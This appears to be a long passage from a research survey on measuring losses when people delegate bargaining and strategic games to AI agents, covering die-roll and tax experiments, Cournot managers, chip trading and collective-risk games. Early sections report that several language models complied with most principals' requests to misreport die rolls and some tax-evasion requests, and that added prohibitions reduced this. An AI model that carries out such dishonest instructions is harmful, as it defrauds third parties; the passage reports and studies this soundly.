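Even with fixed utilities, people don't simply instruct a delegate to do what they would have done themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measures the difference with a task that rewards lying. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning 1 cent for a one, 2 cents for a two and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and a report of ten sixes earned 60.

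The experimenters randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program through one of three interfaces.

| Who reports, and how the participant instructs it | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| The participant reports the rolls | 95% |
| A program, with a rule for what to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| A program, with a choice of example data: honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes | about 50% |
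| A program, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study with 801 people, delegation was optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, and their honesty rates were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to moral discomfort. Someone who writes the rule "if it's a two, report a six" has to spell out the lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit does not. The categories differ somewhat between interfaces, because any dial position short of full accuracy counts as at least some cheating. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

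In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. The writers classified about 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating, while independent raters classified 40% that way. People did not ask for more cheating from machines than from humans. In a similar experiment on tax evasion, participants asked for slightly more cheating from machines, which they wanted to declare 82.9% of income, compared with 85.0% for humans.

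The agents differed far more than the instructions did. When the principal wanted full cheating on the die rolls, machines complied about 95% of the time and people about 40%, although the people earned money for complying. In the tax experiment, where the tax went to the Red Cross, the figures were 61% and 26%. For these tax requests, the working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues reports that humans and machines were equally likely to declare everything against their instructions (35% each), but 39% of the humans declared part of the income, compared with 4% of the machines.

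The guardrail tests of Köbis and colleagues show why a principal's instructions and the text of the message need separate treatment. With no added text, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The researchers then tried six ways of adding a warning. Only one, a flat prohibition on misreporting at the end of the principal's message, stopped all four models from complying in most cases. The principals and their instructions did not change, so an evaluator who holds the instructions fixed would attribute the drop in compliance to the delegate. If the evaluator holds the text fixed instead, the messages with and without the prohibition count as coming from two different principals.

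These models are now old, and newer ones may comply less often. The finding about the interface is more likely to last because it is about people.

It also creates a problem for the baseline. Consider a woman who would report honestly herself but sets the dial to "maximize profit". Delegating gains her 25 cents at the expense of the experimenter, who isn't a principal. She likes money as much as before, but she no longer has to tell the lie herself. An evaluator who knew only her dial setting would infer that she would have cheated in direct play too, but the 95% in the top row suggests that this inference is usually wrong. Data on direct play therefore have to come from people who act for themselves.

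Delegation can make people more or less selfish, and the direction seems to depend on the task. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) found more cooperation when people delegated in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. They also describe an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which principals tended to choose the human agents who would give the least to others, and donations fell. The die and tax experiments involve no second negotiator, so they can't show how principals' instructions change when their delegates bargain with someone else.

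### Instructions as a strategic move

In a negotiation, a principal may tell a delegate to pursue something she doesn't want in order to influence the other side. Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up the freedom to concede. If the seller's assistant cannot accept less than $740 and the buyer knows it, the buyer does best to pay $740. But if the buyer has already sent an assistant that cannot pay more than $660, there is no sale, even though both assistants followed their orders.

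Economists worked out this idea in the 1980s for firms whose owners decide how to pay their managers. Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, 1987) and Sklivas (*The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, 1987) found that owners who care only about profit may not want managers who do the same.

The standard example is a *Cournot duopoly*, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Each unit costs c to make, and the price is P = a − Q, where Q is the total output q₁ + q₂. If the owners choose output themselves, the first earns (a − c − q₁ − q₂) × q₁. This is highest when q₁ = (a − c − q₂)/2, and the same holds for the second firm with the numbers reversed. Both conditions are met when each firm produces (a − c)/3, which gives each owner a profit of

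(a − c)²/9

Now suppose each owner first hires a manager and pays them for a mixture of profit and revenue. A manager who earns something for revenue alone will act as if production were cheaper than it is. Let k₁ and k₂ be the unit costs on which the two managers act. The first manager then produces

q₁ = (a − 2k₁ + k₂)/3

A lower k₁ makes the first firm produce more and its rival produce less. The first owner still pays the true cost c and earns

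(a + k₁ + k₂ − 3c)/3 × (a − 2k₁ + k₂)/3

This is highest when k₁ = (6c − a − k₂)/4. If both owners reason this way, each sets k = c − (a − c)/5, each firm produces 2(a − c)/5, and each owner earns

2(a − c)²/25

That is 18/25 of the profit without managers, a fall of 28%.

With a = $40 and c = $10, the owners earn $100 each if they choose output themselves. If they hire managers, each owner will want a manager who acts as if the cost were $4. The table shows the two owners' profits when each manager acts on either the true cost or $4.

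| | Second manager acts on $10 | Second manager acts on $4 |
|---|---|---|
| First manager acts on $10 | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| First manager acts on $4 | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

Each owner earns more with a manager who acts on $4, whatever the other owner does, so both choose such a manager and each ends up with $72. The owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the managers do exactly what their contracts reward.

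The size and direction of the effect depend on the market. Fershtman and Judd found that owners distort their managers' incentives less when costs are uncertain beforehand, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together. If the firms sell different products and compete on price, owners make their managers less aggressive instead. Sklivas found that the result is then closer to collusion, so delegation benefits the owners at their customers' expense. In the quantity example, the price falls from $20 to $16, and customers gain $88 in total while the owners lose $56. An evaluator who counted the customers as principals would record an overall gain.

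The strategy works only if the rival can see the contract. If the second firm knows nothing about it and keeps producing 10 units, a manager who acts on $4 will produce 13, and the owner will earn $91 instead of $100. People usually keep their prompts private, so this strategic delegation may still be rare among AI agents. Some participants in Project Deal wanted their agents to bargain aggressively, but such a request can serve as a commitment only if the other side knows about it. Strategic delegation would matter more if agents could prove their instructions to each other.

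### Instruction loss as a separate category

The two owners would earn the most together by splitting a monopolist's profit, for $112.50 each. Direct play gives them $100 each, so the inherited loss is $12.50 each. How to classify the next $28 depends on what the evaluator holds fixed. If the owners' utilities are fixed, the $28 is a delegation loss, because it disappears when the owners choose output themselves. If their instructions are fixed instead, the loss is attributable to the owners, because no manager could have followed the contract better.

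Both descriptions are accurate, but each is misleading on its own. "Delegation loss" suggests that better managers would help, and "the owners' loss" suggests that it would exist without managers. It is clearer to divide the delegation loss in two:

direct play − delegates = (direct play − obedient play) + (obedient play − delegates)

*Obedient play* is the outcome if the delegates carry out their instructions competently. The first bracket is the *instruction loss* and the second is the *execution loss*. In the example, the instruction loss is $28 for each owner and the execution loss is zero. If the managers misjudged the market and produced 13 units each, the price would fall to $14 and each owner would earn $52, an execution loss of $20. Better managers could recover the $20, but the owners would have to agree on what to reward to recover the $28.

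Delegation creates the instruction loss, even though the owners would have no reason to distort their managers' incentives if they weren't rivals. They were just as much rivals in direct play, where they earned $100, and hiring managers gave them a new way to commit themselves. If they could have made the same commitment without managers, for instance by signing delivery contracts in advance, direct play would already include the loss, and the loss would be inherited.

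In practice, it is often unclear what counts as obedient play. "Act as if each unit costs $4" has one meaning, but two competent delegates could interpret "get me a good price, but be nice about it" quite differently. When an instruction is ambiguous, the evaluator can only give a range for the instruction loss, based on the plausible readings.

### Evidence from lawyers

Research on lawyers suggests that delegation can either reduce conflict between principals or add to it. Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, argue that clients in a lawsuit often face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both would save money by sharing information and making reasonable demands, but each is tempted to hold back. The clients may never deal with each other again, so neither has much reason to trust the other's promises. Lawyers expect to meet again and have reputations to protect, so a client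 who openly hires a lawyer known for cooperating can make a credible promise that she couldn't make herself. This would be a gain from delegation even if the clients' interests stayed the same. Gilson and Mnookin also recognise that lawyers have their own interests, such as fees that grow with the length of the dispute, and may create conflict where the clients would have cooperated.

*Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) examines arbitration cases, including pay disputes between local governments in New Jersey and their police officers and firefighters, in which the arbitrator had to choose one side's final offer. A side did better when only it had a lawyer, but when both sides had lawyers, the results were about the same as when neither did. Each side therefore has a reason to hire a lawyer, but if both do, they both pay fees for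 roughly the outcome they would have had without lawyers.

Some of the parties in these cases represented themselves, so the cases come unusually close to a comparison between delegates and direct play. But lawyers were not randomly assigned. If parties with weak cases hired lawyers more often, for example, the comparison would understate what a lawyer achieves. The outcome measured was which side won, so the data also cannot show whether lawyers helped the parties find settlements that were better for both.

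### Choosing the delegate

Principals also decide which delegate to use, and their choice can cause losses even if everyone's instructions are sensible. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) treats the design of AI agents as a game between their owners. In its example, two parties negotiate a contract through agents. Each can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. The tool makes the negotiation more efficient and gives the second party more bargaining power. The table lists the first party's payoff, then the second party's.

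| Second party's agent | First party uses the cheap model | First party uses the expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model with the tool | 3.90, 3.90 | 2.51, 5.04 |
| Cheap model, no tool | 4.62, 3.85 | 3.41, 4.81 |
| Expensive model with the tool | 4.05, 2.36 | 2.82, 4.64 |
| Expensive model, no tool | 4.84, 2.24 | 3.91, 4.23 |

The cheap model is always better for the first party, and the cheap model with the tool is always better for the second, so both end up with 3.90. Both would prefer two expensive models and no tool, which would give them 3.91 and 4.23. If the platform banned the tool, both would choose the cheap model and get 4.62 and 3.85. The total would rise from 7.80 to 8.47, the highest in the table, but the second party would be slightly worse off than with the tool allowed.

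In another of their examples, two owners choose whether their agents will communicate in free text or in a structured format. The first owner prefers free text and the second prefers the structured format. If they choose the same format, the owner who prefers it gets 5 and the other gets 3. If they choose different formats, the agents can't work together and each owner loses 2. When both owners randomise according to the mixed equilibrium, they mismatch slightly more than half the time, and their expected total falls from 8 to about 1.8. A mediator could prevent this by promising the first owner a bonus of 6 for choosing free text when the second chooses the structured format. Free text would then be the first owner's best choice whatever the second chose, so the second would choose it too and the mediator would never have to pay the bonus.

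Madmon and Tennenholtz made up these payoffs to illustrate their argument, so the payoffs are not evidence of how often such losses occur. Their model also doesn't let the parties play directly, so we can't tell from it whether they would have done better without agents. The example still matters for experimental design, because if the experimenter assigns an AI model to every principal, the principals never make this choice, and the results omit any loss it would have caused.

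### Delegation designed to leave nobody worse off

Misleading a delegate about its principal's preferences can also help everyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and leave the decision to expert commissions. If both send an army to claim it, they go to war and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both keep their armies at home to defend their borders, each gets 1. Either country could also do without an army, but it would then lose 5 if the other invaded.

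The countries can do better by giving their commissions a false picture of their preferences. Both tell their commissions to raise no army and to value a clash between unarmed claims at −3, the same as war. The commissions then face the same payoffs as before. If they handle both situations the same way, they will clash exactly when they would have gone to war. But an unarmed clash is really worth 1 to each country, and the other outcomes are worth as much as before. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement*, because no principal can end up worse off than under the ordinary instructions, however the delegates would have played.

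The countries don't need to know how likely war is, but an example shows the size of the gain. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission claims the desert with probability 1/4, so the chance of war is 1/16. Each country expects 0.75 under the ordinary instructions and 1 under the new ones, so the instruction loss is −0.25. The commissions are now less aligned with their countries by Sourbut and colleagues' measure, because they fear an outcome that the countries wouldn't mind. Low individual alignment is therefore not always something an evaluator should correct.

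The scheme depends on conditions that may not hold. Each country's instruction must apply only if the other country has given a matching one, since otherwise the other country could invade. The delegates must also avoid moves that are worse for them whatever the other side does, and they must play games with the same structure in the same way. Experimenters could test the last condition on language models by giving the same agents both versions of the game and counting the clashes. If a model is more cautious when the description mentions war than when it mentions an unarmed dispute, the improvement is no longer safe.

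*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the idea to principals who can pay each other. In its example, two players each choose to dare or swerve. They get −9 each if both dare, 3 each if both swerve, and 5 and 1 if only one dares. The second player can also concede, which gives the first 8 and itself nothing, so it would never normally do so. The players agree to choose with meaningless tokens first, then make real moves and payments that depend on the result. If the first player's token is "dare" and the second's is "swerve", the second concedes and receives 3 of the first player's 8. They end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. The agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so the worst improves from −9 to −2. In randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements larger and considerably more common.

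Delegates can also keep their usual strategies and change only what happens when these fail. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that replace an inefficient result with one that is better for both sides. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two sides agreeing to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one.

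The agenda also describes how such an arrangement could change the instructions, since principals have less reason to be moderate if failure does less harm. An agent might demand 60% of a disputed resource whether or not the other side joins the arrangement, but it might have demanded only 50% had it known beforehand that the other side would refuse. An evaluator who takes the 60% demand as fixed will find that the arrangement helps both sides, but one who asks what the principals would have demanded without it may find that it left one side worse off.

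## Using direct human play as the baseline

Once an evaluator has fixed what the principals want, the most obvious way to find out what they would achieve without delegates is to have them play the game themselves. For a fair comparison, the two versions must be identical except for the use of delegates.

### Matching the two versions

People and delegates should play the same game for the same payoffs, with the same information and the same number of turns. It is easy to give them different information by mistake, because people look at a screen and language models read a prompt. In the chip-trading experiment of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, the screen showed people what their chips would be worth if an offer went through. The language models received this kind of figure when responding to an offer, but had to work it out themselves when making one.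 Some of their bad offers may therefore come from errors in arithmetic that the screen did for the human players.

The evaluator should also assign people to direct play or delegation at random. If people choose for themselves, those who find the game hard may be the ones who delegate, and their low scores will look like the delegates' fault. Random assignment matters less when delegates need only a payment schedule from their principals, because the delegates can then replay every starting position the people faced. Replay is useful because starting positions differ in how much players can gain from trading, and three traders who value everything alike can gain nothing.

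The unit of analysis should be the group. One trader's generous offer raises another's result, so three people in a group supply less information than three people in separate groups would. If results come in clusters of m with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall mean is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The chip-trading researchers scored each game as a whole, which avoids the problem within a game. But each group played two games, and they treated the two scores as independent. If the correlation between them were 0.5, the variance would be 1.5 times as large, and a reported standard error of 0.04 should have been about 0.05.

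### Chip trading by people and agents

The experiment had 216 paid participants, who played in groups of three. Each player starts with ten chips of each colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value for each other colour, between 10 cents and $1. The game lasts nine turns. In each turn, one player offers to trade chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, one of them is picked at random to make the trade. Everyone sees all the holdings and trades, but not the others' values. The players' pay depends on how much their chips gain in value, so their preferences are induced values in Smith's sense. The game had versions with two, three and four colours, and 24 groups played each version twice.

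The researchers then gave the same 144 starting positions to groups of AI agents. Some groups ran on GPT-4o and others on Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models. A third kind consisted of Bayesian agents, programs written for this game. Each Bayesian agent keeps a list of the values the other players might have. It makes the offer with the highest expected gain, based on the profit and the chance of acceptance. After each response, it deletes the values that the response rules out.

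Each group's score is its share of the *Pareto bound*, the largest joint surplus that leaves no player worse off than at the start. Suppose three players in the two-colour version value red chips at 20, 60 and 90 cents. The third player values red chips most, so she should buy as many as she can. She can buy all ten from the first player for four green chips, and five from the second for her other six. This leaves both sellers as well off as before and gains her $8.50, which is the bound. Only someone who knew all three private values could work out these trades, so we shouldn't expect real players to reach the bound.

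| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Bayesian agents | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

With three colours, people fell 41% short of the bound, which is the inherited loss. The delegation loss was 17 percentage points for Gemini, −3 for GPT-4o and −21 for the Bayesian agents. GPT-4o's surplus did not differ clearly from people's in any version. The Bayesian agents did clearly better than people in the three- and four-colour versions, but not in the two-colour version. Prompting the language models to compare several candidate offers before choosing one changed the results little.

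### Similar totals from different trading

GPT-4o and people created about the same joint surplus but traded very differently. The table describes the accepted offers in the three-colour version.

| Who made the offer | Average gain for the proposer | Chips given per chip requested (median) |
|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian agents | $3.17 | 0.9 |

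People typically swapped equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o offered more chips than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted. The copies lost little overall because they took turns proposing, so each received generous offers as often as it made them. A tougher opponent would accept such offers without making similar ones. A principal represented by GPT-4o might then do much worse than in direct play, but the experiment had no mixed groups, so we don't know by how much.

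The same gap in the design limits what we can conclude from the Bayesian agents' high scores. A Bayesian agent assumes that others will accept any offer that makes them a profit. This is true of other Bayesian agents, but people sometimes turn down profitable offers.

The researchers also compared each decision with the opportunities that came later. In one game, a player who valued blue chips at 30 cents and red chips at 10 cents swapped nine red for nine blue and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten blue for ten red, which would have been worth $2.00 to her, but she had only one red chip left. GPT-4o often ended up in this position because it committed its chips early. This suggests that it would fare worse in a longer game, where holding chips back is worth more. The early trades were not necessarily mistakes, since the player couldn't have known a better offer was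 coming.

### Giving people access to a delegate

In those games, people and agents never played together. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) later combined them in the same game. In 81 groups of three, 243 people played three games each, in random order. In one, players could ask an advisor to suggest a move; in another, they could draft a move and get comments from a coach; and in the other, they could hand the turn to a delegate, whose move they could not overrule. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, powered all three. Players decided each turn whether to use it, and the others in their group could not see whether they had.

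In simulations, groups made up only of this agent reached 0.595 of the Pareto bound, compared with 0.537 for the people in the earlier study. Groups of people with access to the delegate scored 0.084 above that human baseline (p = 0.033), but the p-value rose to 0.10 after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three such comparisons, one for each kind of help. The differences for the advisor (0.006) and the coach (0.026) were close to zero. This is suggestive evidence that the delegate helped, but there is no evidence that the advisor or the coach did.

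The model was the same in all three games, so Zhu and colleagues looked at what players did with its proposals. In the advisor game, players asked for a suggestion for 55% of their offers. They changed 29% of the suggestions, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only about 30% of the coach's users changed an offer after its comments, and they kept their first decision about whether to accept another player's offer 96% of the time. The delegate's proposals reached the other players unchanged. When asked which they would choose if they played again, 44% of participants chose the advisor and only 19% the delegate.

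Some of this filtering may have been due to haste. Players had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took more than ten of those seconds to respond. Players using the advisor or the coach then had to read the response and decide what to do with it, whereas the delegate acted directly.

The delegate's prompt also told it to avoid very conservative trades, such as one chip for one chip, which the earlier study had identified as a human habit. The human baseline group did not get this advice and might have done better with it. A direct-play group that received the advice would show how much of the gain came from it and how much from the delegate.

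### A control group from an earlier study

Zhu and colleagues had no group that played without AI. They compared their participants with those of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, so the difference of 0.084 includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two studies.

Pay seems to have changed between the studies. Zhu and colleagues describe it as identical, with a $10 base payment, but the earlier study reports a base of $4. Players in the earlier study also received their surplus as a bonus, while those in the later study received their average surplus over three games, so an extra dollar in one game raised their pay by only 33 cents. The later study kept 243 of its 324 recruits, dropping every group in which somebody failed to finish. Those excluded had similar trust in AI and similar experience to those who stayed, but they may have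 differed in patience.

It is unclear which games the baseline of 0.537 comes from. It matches the earlier study's result of 0.54 with four colours, rather than the 0.59 with three, and this is the right comparison because Zhu and colleagues also used four colours. However, they describe the control as 216 people in 72 groups, which is everyone in the earlier study, and the average over all three versions is about 0.58. If the 0.537 comes from the four-colour games, only 24 groups produced it, and the difference of 0.084 is less certain than a calculation with 72 groups implies. If the control should have been the average of all the versions, the difference shrinks to about 0.04, and the games being compared are not equally difficult.

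It is also odd that groups with access to the delegate scored about 0.62, more than the 0.595 for all-agent groups, even though players used the delegate for only about half of their offers. Mixed groups may really do better than all-agent groups, or the later participants may have been better traders than the earlier ones. The advisor and coach groups scored only 0.54 and 0.56, which is some evidence against a large difference in skill, unless the advisor and the coach made people trade worse.

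The comparison between the delegate and the other two kinds of help is more trustworthy because the same people played all three games in random order. The delegate groups were ahead of the advisor groups by about 0.08 and the coach groups by about 0.06. But playing with an advisor or a coach isn't direct play, so we can't use these differences to measure the delegation loss.

### When people choose whether to delegate

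About 65% of players used the delegate for at least one offer. Comparing users with non-users would mix the delegate's effect with differences between the people, so Zhu and colleagues first estimated the effect of having access, whether or not a player used it. At the individual level it was 0.028 (p = 0.067). They then divided this by the share of users:

0.028 / 0.646 ≈ 0.043

This is a common way to estimate the effect on people who use something, but it assumes that access doesn't affect those who don't use it. That assumption is doubtful in a bargaining group, because other players' delegates change the offers that a non-user receives. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate combines the two effects.

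They also found signs of such spillovers. Accepted offers that players made without help created an average joint surplus of $3.11 in the delegate games, compared with $2.68 in the advisor games and $2.75 in the coach games. Players who never used the delegate for an offer gained 0.218 of the bound, slightly more than the 0.201 gained by those who did. The average player in the old control group gained 0.179.

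If these spillovers are real, part of a delegate's benefit goes to people other than its principal. But good traders may have preferred to play by hand rather than give up control of a turn. The advisor games had about as many accepted AI-made offers as the delegate games, of nearly the same quality, yet non-users there did no better than the control group. Zhu and colleagues therefore suspect that self-selection explains at least part of the pattern.

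An experimenter could separate these effects by requiring a randomly chosen number of players in each three-player group, from none to all three, to delegate. The spillover is then the difference in outcomes between a player without a delegate whose two partners both have one and a player in a group with no delegates. A player's own gain is the difference in outcomes between having a delegate and not having one, with the partners' delegates held fixed.

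Requiring people to delegate also has a drawback, since outside the laboratory they usually choose whether to do so. RC Trust (2026) describes a study by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis of direct play, required delegation and optional delegation in four simple games, with a planned 3,200 participants. In the first results, delegation made people more generous when they alone divided a sum of money, but reduced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two other games. People were more likely to delegate again if they had earned more by delegating than by playing themselves. Those who choose to delegate after trying both will therefore tend to be people who happened to earn more by delegating, and an evaluator who studies only them will overestimate its benefits.

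### How the other side reacts

A delegate can change the result without playing any differently from its principal, because other people may treat it differently. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), 2,905 people played five standard two-player games in which ChatGPT could decide for one of the two sides. In some versions chance determined whether ChatGPT took over, and in others the player on that side chose. The opponent usually made one decision for a human counterpart and another for ChatGPT. In a hidden version, the opponent made a single decision without knowing which counterpart they would face.

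People were less cooperative towards ChatGPT, even though a real person received its winnings. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 49% cooperated with ChatGPT and 57% with a human. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can only accept or refuse, offers to ChatGPT were about 6% lower. An index of decisions that benefit both sides was 0.65 with ChatGPT and 0.69 with a human. In the hidden version it was 0.71, so people who thought they might face ChatGPT behaved no worse than people who knew they faced a human.

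Dvorak and colleagues estimate that these reactions reduced the average payoff by 6%. They calculated this by matching people's decisions towards ChatGPT with one another, which leaves out ChatGPT's own decisions. The 6% therefore covers only the loss from people's reactions, not the whole delegation loss. Direct play would avoid this loss, but making the delegate more faithful or more skilful might not remove it.

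Players in the chip-trading study could not see who was using the delegate. If they had known, they might have refused some of the offers that produced the gain. Evaluators who want to predict the effect of delegates in use should disclose them in their experiment as fully as the law or the platform will require.

The experiment also tested whether people resent a deliberate decision to delegate. They were about equally cooperative whether the other player had chosen ChatGPT or had been assigned it at random. Players delegated 38% of their decisions when the other player could see that they had delegated, and 42% when the other player could not.

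### Groups that face a shared loss

An older line of experiments uses the *collective-risk dilemma*, the shared-loss game mentioned earlier. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120, they keep what they have left. Otherwise, they have a 90% chance of losing it.

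Eight of 12 groups met the target in direct play. So did 13 of 15 groups whose members each picked one of five ready-made agents, and seven of eight groups whose members set an agent's rules themselves. With so few groups, these differences could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test comparing the first two results gives a p-value of about 0.36.

The human baseline is also uncertain. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that the direct-play groups came from another experiment, as in the chip-trading comparison. In a still older experiment with the same level of risk, only five of ten human groups succeeded. Most participants with delegates said afterwards that they would rather play the game themselves next time.

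Delegation changes when people decide as well as who acts. Someone who plays directly can stop contributing when others hold back, but someone who picks an agent commits to a plan before seeing what anyone does. In experiments by de Melo and colleagues, people behaved more fairly when they acted through programmed machines, but they were just as fair when they wrote down their own moves in advance for every situation. The benefit may therefore come from planning ahead, which people could do without a delegate. It would be useful to add a third group, who commit to a written plan, to the usual direct-play and delegation groups.

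Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, included direct-play groups in their experiment. They had 115 groups of four try to collect 80 units, with a 50% risk of losing everything if they failed. When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4 units per round, 91% of the direct-play groups succeeded, and significantly fewer of the groups with delegates did. When the options were only 0, 2 or 4 units, success rates did not clearly differ, but the groups with delegates contributed more. They collected an average of 91.8 units in their first game, almost 12 more than they needed, and 79.9 in a second game after reprogramming their agents.

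Whether delegates appear better or worse than people thus depends on a detail of the rules. Tom Lenaerts, one of the researchers, said in a statement from VUB, his university in Brussels, that the agents could not adapt to others' behaviour as flexibly as people do. A player can top up the account in the last round if it is a few units short, but a delegate does so only if somebody planned for this beforehand.

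Success rates are a poor measure of welfare in this version. If four players share the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each has an even chance of keeping 40, which is also worth 20 on average. The worst result is a near miss. If a group collects 76 units, its members have an average of 21 each left and an even chance of losing it, for an expected 10.5. A success rate counts this near miss and contributing nothing as equal failures. With the 90% risk of the earlier experiments, contributing nothing is worth only 4 units on average, so the success rate is a better guide there.

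### Mistakes, habits and fairness

The main objection to using direct play as a baseline is that it reflects more than what people want. People also make mistakes, follow social norms and may never have played the game before. A principal gains when her delegate avoids a mistake she would have made, but if it breaks a norm she cares about, she may be worse off, like the man who wanted a student to be able to afford his bicycle. The objection applies equally to the human negotiators that Imas, Lee and Misra compared with their agents.

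Equal swaps in the chip game are a good test case because they can cost both sides money. In the two-colour version, green chips work like cash, and an equal swap prices a red chip at 50 cents. A seller who values red chips at 60 cents will refuse that price, even if the buyer values them at 90. If they traded three green chips for two red, each would gain 30 cents. In the earlier example, where the players value red chips at 20, 60 and 90 cents, equal swaps can create at most $7.00 of the possible $8.50.

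The researchers attribute equal swaps partly to a concern for fairness, and some participants did write that they tried to be fair. But 112 survey responses described maximising profit, while only 56 described a collaborative strategy. Equal numbers of chips don't mean equal gains either. For example, a player who values red chips at 40 cents and green chips at 50 gains $1 by swapping ten red for ten green, while a partner who values red at 90 cents and green at 50 gains $4. The players could not see each other's values, so they could only check whether the numbers of chips were equal.

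An equal swap may simply be an easy offer to think of. The researchers also tried two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, and about 90% of the models' offers exchanged one chip for one chip. A taste for fairness seems unlikely to explain this. People swapped more chips at a time, though, so their habit of offering equal swaps may have a different cause.

A third possibility is that people offered equal swaps because they expected others to refuse anything else. In the two-colour version, the typical rejected offer from a human player was two chips for three, while the typical accepted offer was an equal swap. A player who cared only about money might therefore have good reason to offer equal swaps to other people, but less reason to offer them to agents that accept any profitable trade.

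Practice rounds can help tell these explanations apart, because mistakes should become rarer as players learn. The existing evidence is thin. Human groups did slightly better in their second game than in their first, but the difference was not statistically clear. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, where players had AI help, the average score was 0.56 in the first and second games and 0.61 in the third (p = 0.096 for first against third). Two or three games are not much practice, since many pairs in Helbing and colleagues' road game needed far longer to learn to take turns. Showing players after each game which trades they had missed would help. Still, a habit that persists after practice is not necessarily a preference, because players may also learn that others refuse unequal offers.

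The evaluator can remove this ambiguity by asking people to choose between finished deals. Each player sees the final payouts for both sides and is guaranteed that the other side will accept. Suppose the player who values red chips at 60 cents can choose between no trade and giving two red chips for three green. If she takes the trade here but never proposes anything like it in the game, she does not object to trading unequal numbers of chips. She either overlooked such trades or expected a refusal.

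Finished deals can also show how much money people would give up for fairness. One deal might pay the player and her partner $3 each, and another $3.50 to her and $1 to her partner. If she takes the equal deal, she gives up 50 cents for a fairer result, and the evaluator should count that preference in her utility. With enough such choices, the evaluator can rescore the agents' results by what people want instead of by money alone. The Bayesian agents' lead of 21 points might shrink if their trades divided the gains very unequally.

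The human players should have about as much practice as the people the delegates will replace. Someone selling a flat for the first time would make beginner's mistakes, and an assistant that avoids them has helped her. If an agent replaces a firm's experienced buyers, a baseline of beginners would be too low. The evaluator could measure both baselines by having some groups play once and others play until their scores stop improving. If a delegate beats the beginners but not the practised players, the beginners might be able to gain the same advantage through training.

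## Using bargaining solutions and equilibria as the baseline

Direct play is often impossible to observe. The principals may have delegated because they lack the time to negotiate, and a firm with thousands of suppliers can't negotiate with each of them just to check its agents. In such cases, an evaluator can compute a baseline from the principals' preferences. One option is a *bargaining solution*, a rule that picks a single agreement from those available. The other is an equilibrium, which predicts what self-interested negotiators will do under particular rules, including possible delay and failure.

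### From preferences to a frontier

The standard method comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). The evaluator lists the possible agreements, works out what happens without one, and gives each principal a utility for every outcome. She then plots the outcomes on a graph with one principal's utility on each axis. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) points out that two negotiations with the same graph count as the same problem, however different they are otherwise, and that some critics object to this.

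Suppose Ann and Ben can run a market stall together for a 12-week season. A full season of selling Ann's bread gives her a utility of 8 and Ben 2. A full season of selling Ben's cheese gives her 0 and him 6. They can divide the weeks as they like, and if they don't agree there is no stall and the disagreement point is (0, 0). If u₁ is Ann's utility and u₂ is Ben's, every full season satisfies

u₁ + 2u₂ = 12, with u₁ at most 8

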